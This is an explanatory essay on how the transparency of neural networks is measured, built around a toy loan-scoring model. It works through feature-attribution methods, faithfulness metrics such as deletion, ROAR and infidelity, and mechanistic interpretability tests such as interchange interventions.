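# Measuring the transparency of neural networks, and the case for putting control before performance

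## What it means to measure the transparency of a neural network

A neural network is transparent to the extent that people can learn enough about how it reaches its outputs to challenge or change them. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure transparency, but they disagree about what the tests should measure and mostly don't say what result would be good enough.

A neural network consists of many small arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function and passes the result on. A training procedure sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network does its task well. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) explains that developers therefore choose how the training runs but not the particular behaviours that come out of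 it, and that the result is a tangle of connections too dense for a person to follow.

A toy case shows that someone can have all of a network's weights and still lack an explanation of its output, even though the weights and the input together determine that output.

### A loan model small enough to read

A hypothetical model for scoring loan applications receives three facts about each applicant: whether her income is low, whether her debt is high, and her postcode. It returns a refusal score of 0.9 if income is low or debt is high, and 0.1 otherwise, so the postcode has no effect. The lender refuses every application that scores 0.5 or more.

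| Income | Debt | Refusal score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | high | 0.9 | refusal |
| low | not high | 0.9 | refusal |
| not low | high | 0.9 | refusal |
| not low | not high | 0.1 | approval |

The applicant has both low income and high debt, so she starts in the top row. If she solves only one of these problems, she moves down a row or two and still gets a refusal. She reaches the bottom row only if she solves both.

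Two units are enough to compute this. Write *i* = 1 for low income and *d* = 1 for high debt (0 otherwise), and let *r*(*z*) be *z* when *z* is positive and 0 when it is not. Then

score = 0.1 + 0.8 · *r*(*i* + *d*) − 0.8 · *r*(*i* + *d* − 1)

which for the applicant gives 0.1 + 1.6 − 0.8 = 0.9. Now add two more units that both take in the postcode as a positive number and pass it on, one with an outgoing weight of 5 and the other with −5. The postcode has acquired the largest weights in the network, and no applicant's score has moved, because the two contributions cancel. Someone who searched the weights for discrimination by neighbourhood would stop at exactly the wrong place.

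A person can work out what a network of four units is doing with pencil and paper, but not a network with millions of weights. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes a doctor who inspects a diagnostic network and gains no insight into its output, a problem called inference opacity. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti gives a deeper reason, taken from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. People build the hardware, the software and the general architecture, but the computer constructs the internal representations, which need not correspond to any concept that a human specialist uses.

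People need explanations, meaning any account of why a model gave an output, such as a ranking of its inputs, a description of its internal parts, or a piece of text. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model does. Researchers have several competing formulas for measuring faithfulness.

### Understanding, challenging and changing a decision

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) sets out three aims that an explanation can serve for a person affected by an automated decision: to understand why the decision was made, to find grounds for contesting it, and to learn what could change to give her a better result next time. An explanation can serve any one of these aims without serving the other two.

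Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, gave two language models 400 short patient cases, of which 144 contained a medical hazard. One of the models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, caught 65 of the 144. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activity as its input. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, the probe would rank the hazardous one higher about 98 times in 100, so the internal activity contained the information needed to tell them apart. But the most successful of four methods for using that information to correct the model's output fixed only 19 of the 79 missed hazards, and it made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

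The failed repairs are a more reliable result than the 53-point gap the paper also reports between the model's internal knowledge and its behaviour. The gap is a ranking score minus a detection rate, which are different quantities, and a probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Both models are also small by 2026 standards.

Understanding does not guarantee a chance to object, either. The loan applicant could read the whole formula and still have nobody to appeal to, and she could have a strong objection without seeing the formula. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as the provision of information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke a decision. This information need not concern the model's internal logic. A rejected job applicant who learns that he would have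 got an interview if he were white has grounds for a review. In their account, a serious possibility of error is enough to open a review, but overturning the decision takes more. Sometimes, as with the loan model, the informative comparison changes two things at once. Changing only an applicant's race to white, or only her gender to male, might not have got her the interview, even though changing both would have.

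A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for a decision to be different. Wachter and colleagues imagine an applicant whose lender refused her a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. If she can make the change, she has recourse. She can earn the extra money without knowing how the model works, and without anyone asking whether the refusal was proper. Huang and Grote conclude that recourse, which aims at a future decision, cannot replace contestability, which aims at a past one. Developers can similarly retrain a model until an unwanted output goes away without learning what caused it.

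Control means people's ability to understand, challenge, correct and stop a model. Each of these abilities has to be measured separately, because a model can do well on one and badly on another. Ratti, adapting a debate about autonomous weapons, points out that putting a person in the loop does not ensure control, since that person may have no influence over the system and no understanding of it. He instead asks that the system respond to the standards its users accept, and that some of those users be able to trace how a result came about. Both conditions can be met to different degrees. Any rule that sets a minimum of control before anyone builds or uses a model, however well the model performs, would need a figure for each ability.

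### Openness is something else

Publishing a model removes secrecy but does not make the model transparent, because it remains just as complex. Wachter and colleagues listed the technical difficulty of explaining complex systems and companies' interest in guarding trade secrets as separate barriers. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) repeats a similar distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, between complexity, which makes a model opaque to everyone, and ownership, which makes it opaque only to people without access. Basu and colleagues chose Qwen 2.5 7B because anyone can download it, but even with full access they could not repair three quarters of its misses.

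A lender's loan formula could be simple enough for any of its clerks to follow, yet kept secret from applicants. Disclosure scores measure openness, so a company could earn top marks for a model that its own engineers do not understand. Openness still matters for testing, because outsiders need access to a network to examine its inside.

### What a standard test has to fix

Comparing the transparency of two models requires a standard test, and the field has few of them. In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026) reviewed eleven surveys of tests for explainable AI (XAI). They found papers that use one metric name for different quantities, and authors who never said what property their metric was meant to measure. They propose that every new metric come with a card stating its assumptions, its known failures and the ways to game it.

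A usable standard has to specify six things before anyone applies it. One is the object being tested, since a score for an explanation method doesn't cover the model, and a score for the model doesn't cover the lender's whole procedure, including its staff. Another is the property being measured, because "transparency" is too vague to measure as it stands. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend separating the argument about what a concept ought to mean from the argument about whether a given instrument captures that meaning. Loan applicants and regulators can join the argument about meaning only if somebody writes the definition down before anyone implements it in code.

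The ground truth is a right answer that the testers know independently of the explanation. The loan model has one because the rule came first. Under that rule the postcode has no influence, so an explanation that gives it any influence is wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) builds known answers of this kind for simple images, tables and time series. A real network trained on real data usually has no ground truth, so testers use substitutes. In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, three doctors labelled every case, which settles whether a patient was in danger but not why the model missed the danger.

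The procedure covers whatever another laboratory would have to repeat, such as the choice of inputs, the number of runs and the interventions (deliberate changes to an input or an internal part, made to see their effect). The fifth thing to settle is the control condition, "control" here in the laboratory sense of a comparison without the ingredient under test. Basu and colleagues show why it is needed. In their other model, Steerling-8B, adjusting internal concepts related to medical hazards fixed 17 of 85 misses, while adjusting randomly chosen concepts fixed 26. Each version also ruined more than half of the 47 detections that had been correct. The difference between the two versions was not statistically significant, so there is no evidence that knowing the right concepts helped.

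The sixth is the pass mark. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review that sorts the field's tests into 41 metrics, found that few of them have a clear threshold for a good explanation. Researchers can rank methods without a threshold, but a regulator needs one to decide whether a lender may use a model.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of a test's results. Validity is the extent to which the test measures what its designers intend. A test must be reliable to be valid, as *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) notes, but it can easily give consistent results while measuring something other than what was intended.

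The deletion test, a popular check on explanations that rank a model's inputs, can be unreliable. The tester removes the inputs that the explanation ranks highest and measures how far the model's confidence falls. A steep fall counts in the explanation's favour. But a network needs a value for every input, so the tester has to replace the removed parts of a picture with something else, such as black pixels, an average colour or a blur. In their example card for this test, Gipiškis and Kurasova record that the score is highly sensitive to that choice. Two laboratories could therefore test the same explanation of the same model and disagree because one used black pixels and the other a realistic filling.

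Suppose everyone agreed to replace the removed parts of a picture with black. The test would then give the same figure every time, but it would not be a valid measure of whether the removed parts were important. A picture with black holes in it may resemble nothing in the model's training data, and the model's confidence may collapse because the picture is strange, whether or not anything important was removed. The figure would therefore measure how the model responds to damaged pictures. Standardising the procedure doesn't fix this, and if anything it leads people to trust a bad test more.

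Wallach and colleagues want testers to examine a measure's validity again in every new context, so evidence that a test works on loan decisions would not justify using it on X-rays. Existing measures give some reason for this caution. According to *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, studies testing the common measures keep finding that many behave unstably across experimental settings.

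### With people or without them

Tests also differ in how much they involve the people an explanation is for. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted these tests into three levels, and *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) still uses that scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. In *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward gives the example of radiologists trying out software that marks fractures on X-rays. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations from another human help people do the same task.

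Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task, so that laypeople can replace costly specialists. A participant might see an input and an explanation, then predict the model's output or say what would have to change to get a different one.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human subjects. It measures a proxy for the quality of an explanation, such as the depth of a decision tree, on the assumption that people find shallow trees easier to read. This is cheap and quick, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy. They also ask that the claim match the test, so a researcher who says that an explanation helps doctors should have tested it with doctors.

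Few papers on explainability test explanations with people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 617 such papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. These figures are approximate because a language model read the papers, and its answers matched the authors' own in 88% of a sample of 25. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. The same team questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods, and 44.1% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose judging work on the insides of networks by the concrete decisions and interventions it makes possible, which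 a computed score can't show either.

In the loan case, a computation can show that an explanation is correct to give the postcode no influence. Researchers need an experiment with people like the applicant to find out whether she would realise from reading the explanation that paying off her debt will not be enough.

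## Testing explanations that rank a model's inputs

A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. For a photograph, the numbers form a heat map over the pixels, and for a loan application, they form a short ranked list. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) describes attributions as the dominant kind of explanation in current practice. Researchers mostly test them by changing the inputs and observing how the output changes. They have many formulas for scoring the result, and two formulas can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

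### Sharing out the applicant's score

A loan applicant with low income and high debt gets a refusal score of 0.9, while someone with neither problem gets 0.1. Attribution methods differ in how much of the 0.8 difference they attribute to income and how much to debt.

Feature ablation replaces one feature at a time with a neutral value, called the baseline, and records how far the output falls. Resetting her income to "not low" leaves the score at 0.9 because her debt is still high. Resetting only her debt doesn't change the score either, so feature ablation gives every feature a zero.

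A saliency map uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. At this application, both units of the loan network are active and their slopes of 0.8 and −0.8 cancel, so the gradient is also zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this problem gradient saturation. The output has already levelled off, so the slope misses features that made a difference before it levelled off. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input. In the loan network, each feature has a slope of 0.8 along the first half of that path and zero along the second, which gives income and debt 0.4 each.

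Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. The features are added one at a time, in every possible order, and each feature's value is the average change in the model's score when it is added. If income is added before debt, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9 and debt adds nothing. If debt is added first, it gets the whole 0.8. The averages are 0.4 for income, 0.4 for debt and 0 for the postcode. The number of orders grows rapidly with the number of features, so Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of inputs with some features masked.

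LIME generates random variations of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to variations closer to the original. Its scores depend on how far from the original input it samples. The loan network's output is flat very close to the applicant, so LIME gives both income and debt a score of zero there. If it instead fits the formula to all four combinations of income and debt with equal weight, it gives each a score of 0.4.

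All these methods correctly assign no importance to the postcode. But the lender could use them to tell the applicant either that neither income nor debt mattered or that both did, and the calculations would be correct in each case.

### Removing inputs in order

*RISE* (2018) introduced the deletion test in the form that most researchers now use, together with a counterpart called insertion. For deletion, the tester records the score *s* after each removal. For insertion, the tester starts from an empty input and restores the features in the same order, from the highest-ranked down. With *n* features,

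deletion = *s*(without the top 1) + *s*(without the top 2) + … + *s*(without all *n*)

insertion = *s*(only the top 1) + *s*(only the top 2) + … + *s*(all *n*)

Researchers usually plot the scores as a curve and report the area under it. A faithful ranking should have a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

For the ranking income, debt, postcode, deletion gives 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If the explanation wrongly puts postcode above debt, deletion gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.9, which is worse, as it should be. Insertion gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7 for both rankings. Low income alone brings the score up to 0.9, so the insertion test cannot detect which input is ranked second.

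*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also found that heat maps with small, sharp regions do better on deletion, while spread-out maps do better on insertion. The paper favours deletion because the altered pictures stay closer to the original. Its own attribution method leads on deletion, and the method introduced in *RISE* leads on insertion. Since each paper was promoting its own method, neither is a neutral guide to which test is better. Bhusal and colleagues have since applied the two tests to concepts such as "fur" instead of pixels, removing the concepts from a network's internal representation.

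Some explanations simply name a set of features without numbers, and researchers call such a set a rationale. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language tasks in which people had marked the passages that support each answer, supplied two formulas for testing one. For an input *x* and a rationale *R*,

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* removed)

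A low sufficiency score is good because it means the named features support the output by themselves, and a high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the output falls without them. *CID* (2025) applied both measures to tables of data, including a heart dataset, and warned that a model's predicted probability can rise as well as fall during these tests when features interact. The loan model has this kind of interaction.

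| Features named | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| income | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| postcode | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| income and debt | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Naming income alone gets a perfect score on sufficiency and the worst possible score on comprehensiveness, where it ties with the postcode.

### Predicting the size of the change

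The tests so far use only the order of the features or a chosen set. Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), uses the numbers themselves. The tester makes some change *I* to the input, uses the attribution φ to predict how far the score will fall, and compares the prediction with the actual fall:

infidelity = average of (φ · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

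Here φ · *I* is each feature's attribution multiplied by the change in that feature, summed over all features. The average is taken over the changes the tester chooses, and a lower value is better. Three changes to the applicant's features are worth testing.

| Features reset | Actual fall | Squared error, Shapley (0.4, 0.4) | Squared error, all zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| income | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
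| debt | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| both | 0.8 | 0 | 0.64 |

The Shapley attribution scores worse than a list of zeros if the tester resets one feature at a time, but if the tester resets both together, it is perfect and the zeros do badly. In a mixture of the two procedures, the Shapley attribution scores better when more than one test in five resets both features. The list of zeros is a realistic alternative because feature ablation and the gradient both produce it.

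The 2019 paper proved a general version of this. Many existing attribution methods minimise infidelity, each under its own choice of changes, so the tester's choice of changes largely determines which method scores best. Infidelity is also unaffected by the attribution given to any feature the tester leaves unchanged. In the table above, an attribution of 100 to the postcode would add nothing to the infidelity, because none of the three tests changes the postcode. In the paper's experiments, the measure agreed with human judgements in a setting with a known right answer, but that supports the measure only for changes like the ones used there.

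### What to put in the gap

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how much deletion and insertion scores depend on the filling that replaces the removed features. For a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, they computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, using 14,000 explanations in all. They repeated the calculation with 11 fillings, including black, random noise, the average colour of the dataset, and the picture's own pixels shuffled. They also tested 9 fillings on 6,000 explanations for a vision transformer, a newer type of image network.

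The deletion rankings changed so much from one filling to another that Picard and colleagues call the test unreliable for comparing methods. Someone could choose the filling to favor a particular method. Insertion rankings looked much steadier on the ResNet50 and a little less so on the transformer.

The steadiness comes from a flaw in the insertion test. Picard and colleagues measured how unnatural each altered picture was for the network by the distance between the network's internal response to it and its response to the nearest training picture. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from pictures far from anything in the training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly natural pictures. An insertion test starts from a blank or scrambled image, so a method scores well if the first few patches it adds bring the picture closer to the training data, whatever the starting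 image looked like.

A good filling would remove the information in a region while keeping the picture a normal input for the network. None of the 11 did both. Fillings that removed more information made the picture stranger. Most fillings also added information of their own, since the network confidently identified an object in an image made only of the filling.

Filling the removed parts of an image with realistic content from a generator can make a correct explanation fail the test. Picard and colleagues use the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies and wolves by the snow behind them. The explanation correctly marks the snow and the tester removes it, but the generator fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image shows a dog in a winter landscape. The classifier's confidence therefore doesn't drop as the test requires.

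Picard and colleagues propose computing, for each network, an image that leaves its last layer with no input. This gave a better compromise than the fillings already in use, but scores are awkward to compare across networks because each network needs its own image. Another group had suggested subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score to get a more stable figure. When Picard and colleagues tried this on 12 methods and 10 fillings, the rankings still changed.

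ResNet50 is an old network by now, but the problem doesn't depend on it, because it appears in a linear model as well. There each feature contributes its value times its weight. If the tester removes features by setting them to zero, the best deletion score goes to any method that ranks features by that product, as integrated gradients does. If the tester adds random noise instead, the feature's value drops out and only its weight matters. (The published proof has the largest weight coming first in the noise case. The noise it specifies lies between 0 and 1, so on average it adds to the score, and the lowest curve comes from starting with the smallest weight. The two fillings still have different winners, which is the point.)

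### Retraining without the inputs

Training a model on the altered inputs is one way to stop them from being unfamiliar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) does this with the remove-and-retrain test, or ROAR. The tester deletes the top-ranked share of features from every example in a dataset, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. A large fall in accuracy means the deleted features carried information the model needed. Because training involves chance, the original experiments repeated it five times for every method and removal level.

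These tests take a lot of computation. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five removal levels with three repetitions, which required 120 training runs. The paper dropped the large ImageNet collection and used the much smaller images of CIFAR-10.

A more basic problem is that the test never examines the model whose decision needed explaining. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR scores a series of retrained models, so it is better at showing which features matter in the dataset. Suppose that in the lender's records people with low incomes cluster in certain postcodes. The tester deletes income and retrains. The new model learns to estimate income from the postcode, so its accuracy hardly drops and income appears not to matter. Yet the original model used income, not the postcode. The ROAR paper acknowledges that when several features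 carry the same information, accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

A retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the answer, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If an explanation picks out a bird very precisely, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole that the network can learn to recognize.

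The most damaging finding is that blurring a heat map can improve its score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), ROAR split the methods into two groups on CIFAR-10. For three methods, including integrated gradients, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. The methods that did best had smooth heat maps, so the researchers smoothed the maps from their own method, and its score rose to match the leaders. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), in a version prepared for a 2026 workshop, reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD. Blurring a heat map adds no knowledge of the model, so a test that gives a blurred map a better score is partly measuring something other than faithfulness.

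### Scrambling the model

The model-randomisation check tests the method that produces the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues, whose 2018 work Picard and colleagues summarise, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, a portion at a time, and looked at whether the heat maps changed. They also trained networks on random labels, from which a network can learn nothing about the classes. If a heat map stays the same after the weights are randomised, it reflects the picture rather than what the network learned. A method that explained loan decisions by listing each applicant's most unusual answers would also fail, because it would give the same list for any model.

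Passing the randomisation test proves little, because a method can pass and still rank inputs wrongly. For example, a method that ranks each feature by the largest weight attached to it would pass, since randomising the loan network would change its ranking. But for the original network, it would put the postcode first because of its weights of 5 and −5, even though these cancel out.

### A toolkit and a large trial

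Testers rarely write these formulas from scratch. Quantus, a software library for evaluating explanations, has 27 metrics according to *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026): nine for faithfulness, six for whether a heat map falls on the right region, four for robustness, three for complexity, three for mathematical axioms and two for randomisation. Quantus accepts any explanation given as a list of feature importances. Most other libraries focus on producing explanations. Captum, the official one for the PyTorch framework, for example, has one faithfulness metric and one robustness metric.

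Pereira and colleagues used Captum and Quantus to test LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation on 32 tabular datasets. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression and two models built from decision trees, then chose up to five cases per class that all three models got right and up to five that all three got wrong. None of the models was a neural network, though all three explanation methods also work on neural networks.

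The study uses five metrics. The faithfulness estimate compares the attributions with the changes in output when features are altered, on a scale from −1 to 1. Selectivity is another name for the deletion test. Average and maximum sensitivity measure how much an explanation changes under 20 small changes to the input, and complexity measures how widely importance is spread across the features. The table gives the mean results on correctly classified cases for models with an F1-score (a measure of accuracy) between 70 and 75%, the largest band in the study.

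| Metric | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (lower is better) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
| Maximum sensitivity (lower is better) | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |
| Complexity (lower is better) | 3.405 | 3.613 | 2.040 |

The metrics in the first two rows are both meant to measure faithfulness, but feature ablation is far ahead on one while all three methods score about the same on the other. Pereira and colleagues suspect that feature ablation does so well on the faithfulness estimate because the method and the metric work alike. Both replace features and record what happens to the output, so the metric comes close to testing the method against itself. On the loan model, feature ablation gave the applicant a list of zeros.

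Kernel SHAP estimated up to 1,776 attributions from only 200 samples, so part of its instability may come from sampling noise. In some bands LIME's mean maximum sensitivity is lower than its mean average sensitivity (0.172 against 0.181 for models scoring 90 to 95%). That cannot happen if both figures come from the same 20 changes on the same scale, so small differences in the two sensitivity rows mean little. Complexity correlated at 0.71 with the number of features in a dataset, partly because its maximum is the logarithm of that number.

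Whether the models had classified a case correctly made little consistent difference. If anything, this is reassuring, because an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a wrong decision, and the person affected by a wrong decision has the most use for such an explanation.

### Different questions or bad instruments

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that conflicts between these metrics are to be expected, because the word "faithfulness" leaves choices open. They write each metric in a common form:

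faithfulness = 𝒜 over ω of ℓ(ω; *s*)

The comparisons, ω, are the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original. The assessment rule, ℓ, uses the model's scores on the original and altered inputs to give the explanation a mark. The aggregation, 𝒜, combines the marks into one number, usually by averaging. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the input without the named features, and the mark is the fall in score. Infidelity uses many comparisons, and the mark is the negative squared error, so that higher is better. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. ROAR does not fit their scheme because it changes the model as well as the input.

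They also built an example with four features, a model score of 20 and three attributions, in which a different attribution scores best on each metric. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's top two features.

| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
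| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A constructed case shows that such conflicts can occur, but not how often. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises older evidence on their frequency from Tomsett and colleagues, who found that several popular metrics correlate only weakly and that a method that ranks first on one often ranks last on another.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these measures conflict because faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and only a definite claim can be accurate. An attribution or a rationale doesn't come with one. Giving "income" as the reason for refusing a loan might mean that low income was enough for a refusal, or that without low income there would have been no refusal. In the loan model the first claim is true and the second is false. Sufficiency tests the first and correctly gives a perfect score, while comprehensiveness tests the second and correctly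 gives the worst score. Measurement error can't explain this conflict, since the model's rule is known. The conflict over infidelity has the same source. Attributions of zero correctly predict what happens when one feature changes, and attributions of 0.4 each correctly predict what happens when both do.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion in 2025, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, that some faithfulness metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". The two views differ on what should happen once testers settle on the same claim. Their results should agree if they conflicted only because the testers were asking different questions, but will still conflict if the metrics are bad.

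Deletion tests still conflict on photographs. They are all meant to show whether the network relied on the marked pixels, and nobody who receives the heat map cares whether the tester covered those pixels with black or with noise. Yet Picard and colleagues found that the ranking depends on this choice. That is hard to present as a reasonable difference of interpretation, and so is the effect of blur on ROAR. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the choice of replacement values may be a matter of meaning or of measurement, depending on the setting. In lending it is a matter of meaning. The applicant wants to know why the lender refused her when it approved others, so the natural replacement values, which photographs lack, are those of an approved applicant. In examining a bank's procedure for writing refusal notices, Shanklin and colleagues argue for using an approved applicant close to the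 approval line.

Fitting a metric into their scheme is also no evidence that the metric is good. Their conditions for admission are formal, and comprehensiveness with its sign reversed meets all of them, even though it would give the best marks for naming features whose removal never lowers the model's score. They would presumably accept this, since they want testers to justify each choice from the setting, but it means that the scheme cannot separate a legitimate reading of faithfulness from a broken test. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) uses a different kind of check that can. The researchers deliberately produced bad explanations, by withholding most of the information their explanation generator normally received, and looked at whether each metric marked them down.

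Shanklin and colleagues are right about the conflicts among sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, and their critics are right about deletion, insertion and ROAR as people use them on images. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. That is sensible if testers also report which claim each metric tests, and if they first vary incidental choices, such as the values that replace removed inputs, and drop any metric whose ranking changes. Averaging the metrics into one grade would hide both their disagreements and their sensitivity to those choices.

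Even an attribution that did well on a sound test could leave out what the applicant most needs to know. Suppose the lender switches to a model that refuses only people with both low income and high debt. Her Shapley values are still 0.4, 0.4 and 0, and their three infidelity errors are still 0.16, 0.16 and 0. Naming income and debt still scores 0 on sufficiency and 0.8 on comprehensiveness. But she can now get the loan by paying off her debt, which wouldn't have worked under the old model. Feature ablation distinguishes the two models. It gives income and debt 0.8 each under the new one, but it gives every input 0 under the old one, which makes her debt look no more relevant than her postcode.

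## Testing explanations of a model's internal workings

The lender's old and new models give the applicant the same Shapley values, although paying off her debt would get her the loan under only one of them. A tester can tell the models apart by looking at what happens between the inputs and the score. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of networks through their internal parts. Its explanations are claims such as "this unit counts the applicant's problems", which predict how changing the unit should affect the output.

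*The Case for Model Science* (Biecek, Longo and colleagues, 2026) compares techniques for studying neural networks with older ones from neuroscience. Training a probe on a network's internal activity resembles recording from a single neuron. Activation patching, which changes an internal part while the network runs, resembles a lesion study, in which researchers infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong after it is damaged. Unlike probing, activation patching can show that a part affects the output.

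### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is one of the network's arithmetic units, and its activation is the number it passes on. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, the researcher Chris Olah explains features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that someone can put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a combination of features and the weights that connect them. In the easiest case, each feature has its own neuron.

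Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes Network Dissection, one way to check whether a neuron matches a concept, on a network that classifies scenes. The tester marks the parts of each picture where the neuron's activation is in its top 1%. A separate model marks where a concept such as "tree" appears. The score is the area both marked divided by the area at least one marked. If the tester marks 100 pixels, the separate model marks 80 and they share 60, the score is 60/120 = 0.5. A high score shows what the neuron responds to, but the network may not use that response.

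Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a combination of them. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* illustrates this with a code in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons make only three pairs, but 100 make 4,950. The code fails when a cat sits on a chair, because all three neurons are then active and "bread" seems present too. It therefore works only if few features occur at once.

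*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose one neuron carries income plus debt and another carries income minus debt. Both neurons respond to both features, but half their sum gives income and half their difference gives debt. There are as many neurons as features, so there is no superposition to explain.

### Swapping a value between two applicants

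A causal test starts with a simple rule that is supposed to describe the network and a hypothesis about which internal part carries which quantity in the rule. The tester runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then runs it on the base again with one of those parts set to the value it had for the source. If the hypothesis is right, the output should match what the rule gives after the same substitution.

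Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which this works:

IIA = (1/*N*) · Σ 1[ network(*b*, part ← *s*) = rule(*b*, quantity ← *s*) ]

Here *N* is the number of pairs, *b* is the base, *s* is the source, the arrow stands for the swap, and 1[…] is 1 when the two sides agree and 0 when they don't.

The loan network's score depends on only two units, A = *r*(*i* + *d*) and B = *r*(*i* + *d* − 1), and equals 0.1 + 0.8A − 0.8B.

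| Problems the applicant has | A | B | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| low income or high debt | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |

We can test the natural reading that A represents the number of problems and that the lender refuses anyone with at least one. We use the applicant as the base and someone with only high debt as the source, so A falls from 2 to 1 while B stays at 1. The reading predicts a refusal, since one problem is enough. But the network's score becomes 0.1 + 0.8 − 0.8 = 0.1, and the lender approves the loan. The reading is wrong, or at least incomplete, because B also depends on the number of problems.

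The four combinations of income and debt give 16 ordered pairs of base and source. The decision after the swap matches the prediction in 14 of them, so the IIA is 87.5%. A part with no effect at all would have an IIA of 62.5%, because swapping it would leave every base applicant's decision unchanged, and the unchanged decision matches the prediction in 10 of the 16 pairs. If the tester compares exact scores instead of decisions, unit A also matches in only 10 pairs, no better than a part with no effect.

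Swapping A and B together gives an IIA of 100%, but income and debt affect the score only through A and B, so swapping both reproduces the source's decision whatever explanation is being tested. A high IIA is informative when the swapped part is small and the rule is specific about what that part does.

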